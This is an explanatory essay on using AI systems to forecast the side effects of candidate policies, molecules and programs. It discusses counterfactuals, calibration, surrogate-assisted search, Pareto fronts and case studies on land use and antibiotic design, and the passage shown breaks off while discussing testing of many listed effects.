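# Using AI to forecast the side effects of candidate solutions, and checking those forecasts

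## What a forecast of side effects claims

Forecasting the side effects of a proposal means predicting, before anyone adopts it, what effects it will have besides the intended ones. Governments do this for laws and roads, drug companies for medicines, and engineers for machines, usually for a handful of proposals at a time. An AI system can generate or screen thousands of policies, molecules or wing shapes and predict the side effects of each. Nobody will read all those predictions closely, let alone test them, so it helps to be exact about what each one claims.

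### The terms, in an invented city

Imagine a city whose council wants shorter journeys and plans to charge drivers for entering the centre. It can choose among ten prices, five sets of hours, five zones and four lists of exemptions, which makes 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 designs. Each design is a *candidate solution*, one option among many that the council could adopt. Shorter journeys are the *intended effect*. A *side effect* is any other effect of the design, good or bad: a change in shop takings, traffic pushed onto streets outside the zone, costs to poorer commuters who cannot change their hours. (In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, "side effects" has a different use: it means disturbances of the agent's surroundings, for which researchers penalise the agent.)

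Suppose the average journey took 32 minutes last year and takes 29 minutes this year, with the charge in force. The charge has not necessarily saved three minutes. The city grew in the meantime, and without the charge the average would have reached 33. That figure is the *counterfactual*: what would have happened had the council not adopted the design. Nobody ever observes it. Analysts have to estimate it, for example from a similar city with no charge. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the outcome with the intervention and the outcome without it. For an outcome $k$ and a design $d$,

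$$\tau_k(d) = Y_k(d) - Y_k(0),$$

where $Y_k(0)$ is the counterfactual. Here that gives 29 − 33 = −4 minutes.

Effects in minutes and pounds are not directly comparable, so forecasters often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, $\tau_k(d)/\sigma_k$, which expresses it in *SD units*. If journey times in the city have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a charge that shortens journeys by 4 minutes has an effect of −0.4 SD. If weekly takings vary between shops with a standard deviation of £3,000, a loss of £300 is −0.1 SD. An effect that is larger in SD units can still matter less, since a driver might hardly notice saving 4 minutes, while a shop with thin margins might close if it lost £300 a week.

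The council cannot try 1,000 designs for the charge on real streets. It has a detailed traffic simulation, but each run takes a day. So its analysts simulate 50 of the designs and fit a model to the results. The fitted model then takes seconds to predict a journey time for each of the other 950. A model used this way is called a *surrogate model*, and the slower test whose result it predicts is the *true evaluation*. The simulation counts as the true evaluation only if the council has good reason to trust it. Otherwise, the true evaluation is a six-month trial of the charge on the streets.

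*Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities or intervals match how often the predicted outcomes happen. For example, traffic should rise on about 70% of the streets where the forecast gave a 70% chance of more traffic. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If the 90% intervals for takings contain the real figure for only 60 shops out of 100, coverage is 60% and the forecaster was overconfident. Good coverage alone is weak evidence that a forecast is useful, since an interval wide enough to include both a collapse and a boom in takings will nearly always contain the real figure.

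### Merton on unanticipated results

In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why purposive action has unanticipated results. By purposive action he meant motivated conduct that involves a choice between alternatives, which describes the council's position well enough. He listed five causes. People do not know enough to foresee everything. They analyse the problem wrongly, or repeat a habit that worked in other circumstances. They want the immediate result so much that they neglect later ones. Their basic values require or forbid an action whatever its long-run results. Finally, the prediction itself can change behaviour, because people who fear an outcome act to prevent it. Merton rejected any blanket verdict for or against planning.

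An AI system might help with the first two causes, ignorance and error. It is less clear how it would help with impatience or fixed values. Self-defeating predictions make forecasts harder to check later. If the city publishes a forecast of heavy traffic on a particular lane, and residents then persuade the council to close the lane, the forecast will look wrong even if it was a good one.

Writers on the subject usually divide unintended results into unexpected benefits, unexpected drawbacks and perverse results. An unexpected benefit of aspirin, a painkiller, is that it helps prevent heart attacks. An unexpected drawback of irrigation is that it can spread waterborne disease. Irrigation can also have a perverse result by leaving salt in the soil, which eventually reduces the yields farmers wanted to raise.

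This division only partly matches the definition of a side effect. A side effect may surprise nobody. For example, the council knows that a charge costs money to the people who pay it. A perverse result is better described as the reverse of the intended effect than as a side effect, as when drivers detour around the zone and the average journey gets longer. A forecaster who assumes the intended effect will happen and predicts only the side effects will miss a perverse result.

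### Four questions that people run together

Suppose an AI system forecasts that a £5 all-day charge "will hurt the shops". Anyone using that forecast has to ask four questions about it.

1. Which effects are possible? Drivers may shop elsewhere, so takings could fall. They could also rise, if quieter streets attract people on foot.
2. How large is each effect? A fall of 1% and a fall of 15% both count as hurt, and only one of them closes shops.
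3. How sure is the forecaster? A predicted fall of 3% with a 90% interval from −4% to −2% is a different basis for action from the same 3% with an interval from −12% to +6%.
4. Does the candidate cause the effect? Takings may fall in the year of the charge because shoppers have moved online, and they would then have fallen without it.

A forecast can be good on one of these questions and bad on another. A long, sensible list of risks from a language model addresses only possibility. A statistical model might predict takings in cities with charges very accurately, with well-calibrated intervals, and still be useless for estimating what the charges cause, because cities that adopt them differ from those that do not. A forecaster can also be far off on the size of an effect and still be well calibrated, if the stated intervals were wide enough to allow for the error.

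### How well people have done without AI

Some of the worst misses concern legislation. Because of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which the US Congress passed in 1969, many American projects need years of study and an environmental document of a thousand pages or more before construction can start. Opponents can delay a project by suing over a study that lacks detail. Construction Physics' *How Predictable Are Laws?*, which also covers the cases below, says that legislators added the provision on impact statements at the last minute, to give some force to what was otherwise a statement of ideals. Congress did not debate the provision, and no major publication covered it. Environmental groups took several months to realise what they could do with it.

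The 401(k) retirement account has a similar history. It grew out of a minor provision of the 1978 Revenue Act, which was officially estimated to have a "negligible effect upon budget receipts". Tens of millions of Americans now use such accounts as their main retirement savings, and the estimated revenue loss from defined contribution plans, the wider class that includes the 401(k), was $61.4 billion in fiscal 2014. In this case, forecasters listed the effect on revenue but got its size wrong, and nobody listed the effect on how Americans save.

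Laws can also do far less than people expect. Since 2021, California has passed several laws to get more homes built, including measures to put apartments on the sites of defunct strip malls and affordable housing on church parking lots. The nonprofit YIMBY Law studied five of them and found "limited to no impact on the state's housing supply", although it favours construction (CalMatters, 2025). Its director cautioned that the laws were still new (Building Design+Construction, *California’s pro-housing laws having little impact*, 2025). A CalMatters commentary that November was titled *California’s pro-housing laws have failed to raise new home numbers* (2025). But the laws may have had an effect even if the number of new homes did not rise, because construction might otherwise have fallen. Finding out would require an estimate of how many homes would have been built without the laws.

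People retell such cases because they are extreme, so the cases are a poor guide to how often laws turn out differently than expected. The Construction Physics essay tried to estimate how often this happens, using a random sample of five federal laws of at least ten pages from each year between 1976 and 2023. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, researched what people expected of each law at the time and what the law then did. The model scored the gap from −10, for near-total failure, to +10, for effects far larger than expected or of a different kind. Of the 239 laws it could assess, 95 (40%) scored between −1 and 1, 49 between −2 and −4, and 68 between 2 and 4. About 11% scored at least 5 points away from zero in either direction.

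That is mildly reassuring about laws, but the number is uncertain. The author calls the results preliminary and kept finding effects that the model had overlooked. The expected effect is often a guess. For example, a 1988 act set the goal of making indoor air as free of radon as outdoor air, which its drafters probably never expected to achieve, and the model marked it down only slightly, at −2. It is also hard to divide credit between laws. A 1978 drug law introduced civil forfeiture of drug proceeds, but a 1984 act did most to expand it, and the model settled on +4 for the earlier law. The scale also uses a single number for both misjudging the size of an effect and failing to list it at all. The model rated each law from documents, with the outcome available to it and no control group.

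Predictions in environmental impact statements are easier to check, because they are written down and later monitoring can measure what happened. *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) was the first national audit of such predictions. Buckley discarded the many vague statements and kept only predictions that were quantified, critical and testable. Their accuracy averaged 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. This figure measures how close the predicted values were to the actual ones, not the share of predictions that were right. Accuracy averaged 53% where the impact was as severe as predicted or less so, but only 33% where it was worse than predicted, which is when a regulator would most want to know.

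In a British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could audit 488 of them, and judged 383 of those, or 79%, "accurate" or "nearly accurate". They could not check the other 377, mostly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the answer depended on time. The 79% is higher than Buckley's figure, but much of the gap may come from the standard used, since "nearly accurate" is a looser test than closeness to a measured number. The 383 predictions are 44% of all 865, which matches Buckley's figure only by coincidence.

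Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, similarly reports that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate or underestimate its size. This contrasts sharply with NEPA and the 401(k). One likely reason is that a quarry or bypass resembles earlier ones, so assessors can work from a known list of impacts, whereas the effects of a law depend more on what lawyers, employers and campaigners invent in response.

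A forecast can name the right side effect but wrongly predict that it will be prevented, as has happened in mining. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, by Maest and Kuipers, compared predictions with operating records at 25 American mines. At 76% of them, mining had pushed contaminants in surface water or groundwater over the limits. According to the campaign group Earthworks, which summarised the research, every mine had been predicted to comply before operations began. The forecasters knew about metals and cyanide but overestimated how well the countermeasures would work, and those measures failed at 64% of the mines. Mines that were close to water and had a moderate to high potential for acid drainage or leaching went over the limits more often, and these warning signs were visible beforehand. The 25 mines were not a random sample, since they were chosen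 partly because their records were easy to access, but their main characteristics resembled those of the wider group of 71 whose documents Maest and Kuipers reviewed.

Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited three coal mines in British Columbia, all in the critical habitat of endangered caribou, and found that 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast tax revenue had materialised. Three mines prove little about mining in general, but the direction of the error matters because decision-makers often approve such projects on the ground that the benefits outweigh the harm. In both mining studies, the errors made the projects look better than they were. Forecasters with a stake in the project could produce that pattern. So could selection alone, because projects with overly optimistic forecasts are more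 likely to be approved, and approved projects therefore tend to fall short of their forecasts (the optimizer's curse).

There is almost no record of how confident forecasters were. Impact assessments tend to leave out uncertainty, as EIANZ notes, partly because practitioners want to look confident and avoid challenge. Without stated probabilities or intervals, nobody can compute calibration or coverage. There is also little evidence on causal claims, because an audit usually compares a prediction with a measurement and has no control group, unlike exercises in which people forecast the results of randomised trials. In some fields, even comparisons of predictions with measurements are rare. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal from AASHTO, the association of American state transport officials, reports limited or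 no information on the accuracy of NEPA predictions.

### The steps of an AI-based process

Forecasting side effects with AI requires answering the same four questions for many more candidates at once. In the congestion-charge city, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The council states its goal, the outcomes it will measure and what it expects to happen if it adopts no charge.
2. The system generates the 1,000 designs. Analysts run the true evaluation on a few, and a surrogate model trained on those results scores the rest.
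3. For the designs that still look promising, the system lists possible side effects, including ones that nobody on the council has named. An important addition sends the process back to step 2, because a surrogate trained on journey times gives no information about shop takings.
4. The system predicts the size of each effect, with a probability or an interval.
5. Analysts work out how much of each predicted change the charge would itself cause.
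6. The council weighs the intended effect against the side effects and draws up a shortlist.
7. Analysts put the shortlisted designs through the true evaluation. They also test the forecasting method on past charges in other cities, where the outcome is known but the system has not seen it.
8. The council decides whether the forecasts are good enough to act on. If it adopts a design, it files the forecast with a date on it and goes on measuring, for years in the case of slow effects such as shops moving away, so that somebody can score the forecast against what happened.

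## How AI searches many candidates by their predicted effects

A surrogate model can score all 1,000 of the council's designs, so the system can simply pick the one with the best score. If the council could instead set a separate price for each of twelve hours of the day, choosing from ten prices each time, there would be 10¹² possible schedules. At a thousand predictions a second, scoring them all would take more than 30 years, so the system has to find good schedules while scoring only a tiny fraction of them.

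### The search loop

The usual method is to start with a batch of candidates and improve it round by round.

1. *Propose.* The system draws up 100 schedules. Most are random, but analysts can add some of their own, such as a flat £5 charge.
2. *Score.* The surrogate predicts the effects of each schedule.
3. *Keep.* The system keeps the 20 schedules with the best predicted effects and drops the rest.
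4. *Vary.* It makes 80 new schedules from the survivors, by changing a price here and there or by joining the morning prices of one to the afternoon prices of another.
5. *Repeat.* The new batch goes back to step 2, perhaps a hundred times.
6. *Test.* Analysts put the best few schedules through the true evaluation. They add the results to the surrogate's training data and, if the predictions were poor, run the search again.

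Programs that vary and select candidates in this way are called *evolutionary* or *genetic algorithms*. A hundred rounds of 100 schedules take at most 10,000 predictions, or about ten seconds at the same speed. The traffic simulation takes a day per run, so it would need 27 years. The method relies on good schedules resembling other good schedules. If changing one price by £1 changed the effects unpredictably, varying the survivors would work no better than drawing new schedules at random.

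Engineers and chemists use much the same loop to search for wing shapes and new materials. In every field, someone has to decide what "best" means in step 3, including how to count side effects.

### Cost, limit or separate objective

Suppose the surrogate has predicted two effects for five designs. The figures are invented.

| Design | Charge | Minutes saved per journey | Weekly takings lost per shop |
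|---|---|---|---|
| A | £3, peak hours | 2.0 | £40 |
| B | £5, peak hours | 3.5 | £90 |
| C | £5, all day | 4.0 | £300 |
| D | £8, peak hours | 4.5 | £210 |
| E | £10, all day | 6.0 | £600 |

The council could treat the lost takings as a *cost* and subtract them from the benefit, but it would then need an exchange rate between minutes and pounds. If a minute saved is worth £100 of weekly takings per shop, design B scores 3.5 − 0.9 = 2.6, the highest of the five. At £200 a minute design D scores highest, and at £400 design E does. The search's answer therefore depends on an exchange rate that the council may never have discussed.

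A second option is to set a *limit*. The council might rule out any design that costs the average shop more than £100 a week and choose the fastest of the rest, which is B. With a limit of £250, the choice would be D. A limit suits harms that the council would not accept for any saving in time. But it is crude near the threshold, because it treats a loss of £99 as harmless and rules out a design with a loss of £101 however much time that design saves.

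The council could also keep the lost takings as a *separate objective* and decide on the trade-off later. One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Design D dominates C because it saves more time and costs the shops less. No design in the table dominates A, B, D or E, so these four make up the *Pareto front*. Any design that beats one of them on one objective is worse on another. The system gives the council these four designs, and the council still has to choose between them.

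The front can contain options that don't rank first at any exchange rate. If D saved only 4 minutes, it would still be on the front, but B or E would beat it at every exchange rate. A council that only ranked options by exchange rate would not learn that this compromise exists.

Which designs are on the front depends on the objectives being compared. If the council added a column for traffic on streets outside the zone, and C did best there, C would rejoin the front. With many columns, hardly any design dominates another, so the front rules out few designs. A side effect without a column has no influence on the search, however large it is.

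### Evolving policies for land use

*Evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription* (ESP) uses the loop to search for a policy, a rule that gives an action in every situation, rather than a single best design as in the earlier examples. Analysts first collect records of past decisions, each containing the context $C$, the action taken $A$ and the outcomes $O$ that followed. They train a *predictor* on these records, so that $P_d(C, A) = O$. Then they evolve a *prescriptor*, usually a small neural network, that maps a context to an action, $P_s(C) = A$. The best actions aren't known in advance, so there are no correct answers to train the prescriptor on. The system runs each candidate prescriptor on many contexts, scores its actions with the predictor, and keeps and varies the best prescriptors.

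Miikkulainen's *Neural Networks for Decision AI* describes the full version, in which people then apply the best prescriptor in practice, collect new data and retrain the predictor. He gives indoor farming as an example of a related system, in which the surrogate scored millions of growing recipes and the growers planted hundreds. The search found a preference for 24-hour light and a trade-off between size and taste. A crop takes weeks to grow, so growers can soon find out where the surrogate was wrong.

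Land use is harder to test. In *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, Young, Francon and colleagues (2023) looked for changes in land use that would store more carbon. Their data on past land use give the share of forest, crops, pasture and other uses each year in quarter-degree cells (about 28 km across at the equator) covering the world. The carbon figures come from BLUE, a model that estimates the long-term emissions from each change in land use. BLUE is too slow to run during a search, so they trained a neural network on about 39 million of its results, for 1851 to 2011, and used it as the predictor.

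The search had two objectives, to cut emissions and to change as little land as possible. The second is a rough stand-in for cost and disruption. Young and colleagues treated two harms as absolute limits by barring prescriptors from changing cities or *primary* land, which people have never cleared or farmed. They started with 100 prescriptors, including one that changed nothing and one that turned all the land it could into forest, and ran 100 rounds. Without those two prescriptors at the start, ten separate runs failed to find the half of the front with small changes, the half a government would be most likely to use.

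For comparison, two simple rules also converted land to forest. One took the same proportion from every type of land, and the other started with the type that a linear model rated worst for carbon. Both changed 19.8% of the land on average, with predicted uptakes of 12 and 14 tonnes of carbon per hectare. An evolved prescriptor changed 19.7%, with a predicted uptake of 18 tonnes. Across the whole front, the evolved prescriptors covered 0.616 of the possible area of trade-offs, compared with 0.566 and 0.512 for the simple rules, although the rules did slightly better where changes were small.

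That evolved prescriptor beat the better rule on both objectives in only 1 of 24,204 test cases. It still did better on average, by leaving most places nearly unchanged and making very large changes in a few, such as parts of the US Midwest and South Asia where crops grow well. University of Texas at Austin's *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use* presents this as a lesson in choosing where to act. Concentrating the changes in a few places is also a side effect that neither objective measures. Both objectives count converting all the farmland in one district the same as converting a fifth of it in each of five districts of equal size, but the people who live there would not consider the two equivalent.

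The first search also had no objective for food. Its evolved prescriptors mostly turned cropland into forest, which could cause food shortages, so Young and colleagues ran the search again with crop loss as a third objective. Some of the new prescriptors beat the better rule on all three objectives. The one they examined did so by converting slightly less cropland and more pasture. Part of the loss therefore moved from crops, which now had their own objective, to pasture, which counted only towards the total area changed.

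Very little of this has been tested outside the model. The 18 tonnes are a neural network's prediction of what BLUE would estimate, and BLUE leaves out fires, droughts and the effect of a warmer climate on plant growth. Young and colleagues checked the predictor against BLUE's figures for real changes in 2012 to 2021, which it had not seen in training. That is a fair test on ordinary changes, but the prescribed changes are often far from ordinary. The researchers report no field test and call the system a proof of concept. Running BLUE on a sample of prescriptions would be an easy next step, though it would test only the predictor, not BLUE. The study's actions are percentages of land, and it has no model of how landowners respond to a tax credit, so it does not support the University of Texas at Austin's claim that legislators can use the tool to explore how incentives such as tax credits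 would alter land use.

The same group had earlier used ESP on COVID-19 restrictions. The two objectives were future cases and the strictness of the rules, a proxy for economic cost. Governments did use this output. Iceland asked for advice on opening schools in 2021, and the University of Texas at Austin credits the recommendations with helping to set effective policies, but the university doesn't compare the results with what other rules would have done. Miikkulainen's own list of results includes a miss, the omicron surge of December 2021.

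### Screening molecules for activity and toxicity

In drug discovery, the true evaluation is a laboratory test, which researchers routinely run. An antibiotic has to kill bacteria without killing the patient's cells, so the obvious side effect to predict is toxicity to those cells.

In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues searched for drugs against the bacteria *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, which causes gonorrhoea, and *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. Their surrogates were neural networks that take a molecule's structure and output a score between 0 and 1. The networks that predicted antibacterial activity were trained on laboratory tests of about 39,000 compounds on each species. Three more networks predicted toxicity to human liver cancer cells, muscle cells and lung cells.

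For gonorrhoea, the researchers began with 45,858,026 chemical fragments, small pieces from which chemists can build a drug. The activity model picked out 3,844,505 of them. The researchers then dropped every fragment that any of the three toxicity models scored above 0.5, and any that contained structures known to cause trouble or were too similar to existing antibiotics. That left 1,156,945 fragments.

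Before designing anything new, they checked whether these fragments pointed to real antibiotics. They applied similar filters to a library of 799,149 existing compounds and tested 66 that contained one of the fragments. Seven, about one in ten, stopped the bacteria from growing. Two of the seven, which shared a fragment called F1, show that passing a toxicity cut-off guarantees little. Both passed all three toxicity models but harmed human cells at only two to eight times the concentration that stopped the bacteria.

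The researchers then designed new molecules starting from F1. A genetic algorithm added, swapped and removed groups of atoms, and only molecules with a predicted activity above 0.7 went on to the next round. Five rounds produced 518,203 molecules. A neural network that builds a molecule outward from a fragment produced another 6,937,677. After filtering for activity, toxicity, novelty and ease of manufacture, 285 molecules remained from the genetic algorithm and 678 from the neural network. MIT News gives the figures for *S. aureus*, and the totals in the paper imply the 285 and 678 for gonorrhoea.

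| Stage | *N. gonorrhoeae* | *S. aureus* |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules generated | about 7.5 million | over 29 million |
| Left after filtering | 963 | about 90 |
| Made and tested | 2 | 22 |
| Active against the bacteria | 1 | 6 |

Two of the seven active compounds stood out. In mice, NG1 reduced gonorrhoea infections and DN1 cleared a skin infection caused by MRSA, a strain of *S. aureus* that resists common antibiotics. Both seem to attack bacteria in ways existing drugs do not. This evidence is much stronger than the land-use study's, because the molecules exist and researchers measured their effects.

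Seven out of 24 is a good success rate, but measuring how much the models helped would require knowing how many of 24 molecules chosen by chemists without the models would have worked. The laboratory tests also reveal only the molecules that the models wrongly passed. If a toxicity model wrongly rejected a safe and effective molecule, the tests would miss it, because it would be among the millions that nobody made.

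Screening for toxicity to three kinds of cell in a dish would miss allergic reactions and organ damage that appears after months of treatment. Researchers also have to decide how much toxicity to tolerate. The best compound in *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* stopped *E. coli* at 1.6 micromolar and harmed human kidney cells at 10 micromolar, about six times that concentration. Nitrofurantoin, an approved drug of the same family, had a narrower margin, so a strict limit on toxicity might have excluded both.

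### Searching over programs

Language models have extended the loop to candidates that are hard to vary at random, such as computer programs. Changing a random character in a program usually breaks it, but a language model can rewrite the program so that it still runs and does something slightly different.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google. The language model receives a task and a previous attempt at a program, then writes a new version. The system runs the new version and scores it. A method called *tree search* then picks which version to develop next, dividing its attempts between versions that already score well and less explored ones that might lead to better scores. On 16 data-science competitions, the system beat the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the language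 model, which suggests that building on earlier attempts improves results beyond what more attempts alone would achieve.

One of the scientific tasks was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories while removing the differences the laboratories introduced. Of 87 methods the system wrote, 40 scored higher than every published method on a public leaderboard. The best joined two existing methods, an idea that first appeared at attempt 429, and scored 14% higher than the best published method. Aygün and colleagues ran the search on one dataset and reported scores on others, so the programs could not score well just by fitting the leaderboard's data.

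This works only for what they call *scorable tasks*, where software can be optimized for a measurable quality score, typically how well it fits existing observations. The score comes back soon after the program runs, so the system can make hundreds of attempts.

Most social side effects have no such scorer. Suppose a search generates a proposal for a congestion charge, and somebody wants to score its effect on shops. Nobody can measure the shops' takings under the charge until the city has adopted it and waited. Even then, analysts have to estimate what the takings would have been without it. The city can also try only one design at a time, and each trial changes the conditions for the next, because a shop that has closed does not reopen when the council changes the price. Some effects, such as a loss of trust in the council, have no agreed measure.

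In another task from the same paper, the system wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in American states up to three weeks ahead. Its forecasts for the 2024–25 season had an average error score of 26, where lower is better, against 29 for the combined forecast coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This test was retrospective, but the score is sound because hospitals report how many people they admit. There is no record of how many people they would have admitted if the schools had closed, so the same search could not score programs that predict the effect of closing schools unless somebody first estimated that effect by other means.

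A developer could fill the gap by having a second language model rate each policy for harm, which would take seconds and let the loop run. But each rating would be another forecast, and the search would favour policies whose harm the second model underestimates.

### What the search needs from its predictor

Average accuracy on past cases is a poor guide to how well a predictor will work in a search. In the land-use study, Young and colleagues compared a neural network with a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees. Globally, the forest was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.045 tonnes of carbon per hectare against 0.050 for the neural network. They chose the neural network anyway because past changes in land use were mostly small, and the forest predicted small effects even for the conversion of an entire cell. A search that relied on the forest would have shown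 almost no benefit from large changes.

The choice was reasonable, but there is little evidence for the neural network's larger figures. The network broadly agreed with BLUE on whether each kind of conversion would release or absorb carbon and on which kinds were better, but this is weaker evidence than agreement on the amounts. It also wrongly predicted that converting some deserts and parts of Siberia to crops would release large amounts of carbon. A search tends to move away from the past cases used to train its predictor, because its purpose is to find something better than what people have already tried.

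How much an error matters depends on how the search treats the side effect. Suppose the surrogate understates the weekly loss of takings by £50 for every design. The same designs stay on the Pareto front, and their ranking at any exchange rate doesn't change, but a limit of £100 now admits designs that actually lose up to £150. If the surrogate understates the loss only for unusual designs, the Pareto front, the ranking and the limit all become unreliable, and the search drifts towards the unusual designs because their predicted losses are too low.

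It therefore helps if the predictor also estimates its own uncertainty. Miikkulainen describes a method that trains a second model on the first one's errors, which gives each prediction a correction and an uncertainty interval. A search could then rank candidates with wide intervals lower, or send them for testing. Young and colleagues had this method available but had not yet used it, so their prescriptors relied on guesses about unfamiliar kinds of change as much as on any other prediction.

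### What better prediction is worth

*Superhuman science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) presents an economic model of this kind of search as a way of deciding what to test. An innovator has a vast number of possible combinations to choose from. A predictor ranks them by their probability of success, and the innovator pays to test them from the top down. In the simplest case, a combination is worth testing if its probability of success times the value of a success is at least the cost of a test.

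A firm might have 1,000 molecules, of which 50 would work. A success is worth £100,000 and a test costs £10,000, so a molecule is worth testing if its chance of working is at least 10%. With no predictor, each molecule has a 5% chance and the firm tests none. If a predictor picks out 100 molecules with a 30% chance each, the firm tests those and expects 30 successes and a gain of £2 million after costs. A better predictor might pick out 40 with a 90% chance each, giving the firm an expected 36 successes and a gain of £3.2 million after costs.

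The first predictor raised the number of tests from 0 to 100, and the better one cut it to 40 while earning more. Agrawal and colleagues likewise find that better prediction raises the expected value of innovation but can increase or decrease the demand for testing. Which happens depends partly on whether the innovator wants every success or, like a council choosing a congestion charge, only one.

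They also find that later bottlenecks make prediction less valuable. If a test in the example cost £50,000, the first predictor would be worth nothing, because even its favoured molecules would not repay testing. The better predictor would be worth £1.6 million, half as much as before. Something similar happened in the antibiotic study, where 963 candidates for gonorrhoea led researchers to make only two molecules. An easier way to make the candidates would probably have helped more than generating ten times as many.

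The model assumes that the predicted probabilities are unbiased and that the final test settles whether a candidate works, but neither assumption is safe for side effects. A six-month trial of a congestion charge will measure journey times well enough, but it will miss any shops that move away in the third year. A longer trial may therefore help a council more than a better way to predict journey times.

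Agrawal and colleagues also point out that firms have little reason to publish data from failed experiments. They add that firms run too few experiments in thinly explored parts of the search space, where success is less likely but each result would improve later predictions for everyone. The council faces a similar choice on a smaller scale when it decides which 50 designs to simulate. If it simulates only the designs it already likes, the surrogate will have little basis for predicting the effects of the rest.

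## How side effects are found before anyone has listed them

A search leaves out any side effect that has no column in the council's table, so somebody has to name the side effects first. They could easily forget, for example, the cleaners who drive in at five in the morning because no bus runs that early.

### Where a list comes from

A language model is the cheapest source of possible side effects. If the council asks it for the side effects of a congestion charge, the answer will probably contain a dozen familiar ones, such as lower shop takings and traffic outside the zone. Analysts can get a longer list by splitting the question. They can ask about one *affected group* at a time, such as cleaners, delivery firms or disabled people who depend on a car. They can also ask the model to follow a *causal chain*. For example, fewer cars let buses run faster, faster buses need fewer drivers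 for the same timetable, and the operator may then cut jobs. Or they can fix a *time horizon*, because visitors will be confused in the first week, while offices may have moved to the edge of the city by the tenth year. Asking about ten groups at four horizons takes 40 prompts, and five effects from each prompt give a list of 200.

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, found some evidence that splitting the question into narrower ones helps. They asked GPT-4 for stories about the harm generative AI might do in the news media, and compared them with a list of 50 types of impact, grouped under ten themes, which earlier research had drawn from stories written by people. When the prompt named only a theme, GPT-4 had ten attempts at each theme and covered every type of impact in only one of them. For well-being, nine in ten stories dealt with mental harm and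 none with physical harm. When the prompt named the type, GPT-4 wrote usable stories for 39 of the 50. Some of the failed stories returned to subjects GPT-4 had often written about. For example, a prompt about attribution produced another story about misinformation.

Repeating the same broad question therefore mostly returns the same answers. The model was from early 2024, and newer ones may give more varied answers. But the remedy needed a list of 50 types that people had already made, which a council facing a new kind of policy doesn't have. The council can still list groups and time horizons without knowing any of the effects.

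A system can also look for side effects in evaluations of similar cases, such as charges in other cities. It can extract each effect that the evaluators reported and check whether the conditions behind it hold here too. Every effect on the list has been reported somewhere, but the list omits any that the evaluators did not look for. Retrieval works better for quarries and bypasses than for a law with no close precedent.

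A model can learn directly from past cases when thousands are on record. For example, large databases hold drug labels and reports from doctors and patients, and a model trained on them can suggest a drug's side effects from those of similar drugs.

### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how good a list is:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real effects on the list}}{\text{all real effects}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{real effects on the list}}{\text{all effects on the list}}.$$

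Suppose 10 of the 200 listed effects are real, and the charge has 16 real side effects in all. Recall is 10/16, or about 63%, and precision is 10/200, or 5%. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A longer list usually has better recall, and a list containing only one effect that is sure to be real has perfect precision.

The council cannot calculate recall when it draws up the list, because the denominator includes the six effects that nobody thought of. Even ten years later, it will know only about effects that somebody measured. Precision is a little easier to estimate, because analysts can test a sample of the listed effects if they have data.

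GPT-4's coverage of the 50 types is a weak substitute for recall, because the types are harms that people imagined. Some may never happen, and the list may be missing others.

### Stories about a law

Barnett and colleagues also used the stories to judge a law. They gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency duties for AI systems, and had it rewrite each story as if the law were in force. They then asked 234 people to rate the stories from 1 to 5, with six people reading each of 117 pairs.

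The raters found the original stories plausible (3.94 on average) and fairly severe (3.66). With the law in force, severity fell by 0.38 points and the rated number of people affected by 0.23. Severity fell significantly for some harms, such as those to jobs, but not for harms to security or social cohesion. One of the largest falls, two points, was for a story about a reader named Mary who felt trapped among partisan articles. In the rewritten version, labels on AI-written articles led her to question them and look for human authors with other views.

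A forecast of the law's effects would have to establish whether real readers respond to labels as Mary did. The raters judged a story that GPT-4 wrote on the assumption that they would. The ratings therefore measure how convincing the story is, which is useful for starting a discussion but provides little evidence about the size of the effect. The exercise also covers only whether the law reduces harms already on a list. Finding a side effect of the law itself, such as small newspapers giving up useful tools to avoid the paperwork, would need a separate prompt.

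Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, put the stories inside a search. For political manipulation, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, such as stronger teaching of digital literacy in schools, which allow more than two billion combinations. A genetic algorithm proposes combinations, a language model rewrites the stories under each one, and a model aligned to public ratings scores the result. The total score is

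$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D,$$

where $M$ is the fall in rated harm, $C$ is a cost that a panel of the researchers assigned, and $D$ is how much the public wanted the measures. With equal weights, the search picks only a few cheap and popular measures. With most weight on harm, it picks many.

Barnett and colleagues state that $M$ measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they offer the output as a starting point for deliberation. That caution matters more here than in the earlier study, because a search can favour combinations only because their stories read well.

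### Testing two hundred effects at once

A better check is to test each listed effect against data. Suppose the council tests all 200 at the 5% level, using records from cities that already charge drivers. Each test then has a 5% chance of finding an effect when none exists. The council has enough data for 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of finding an effect when it does exist.

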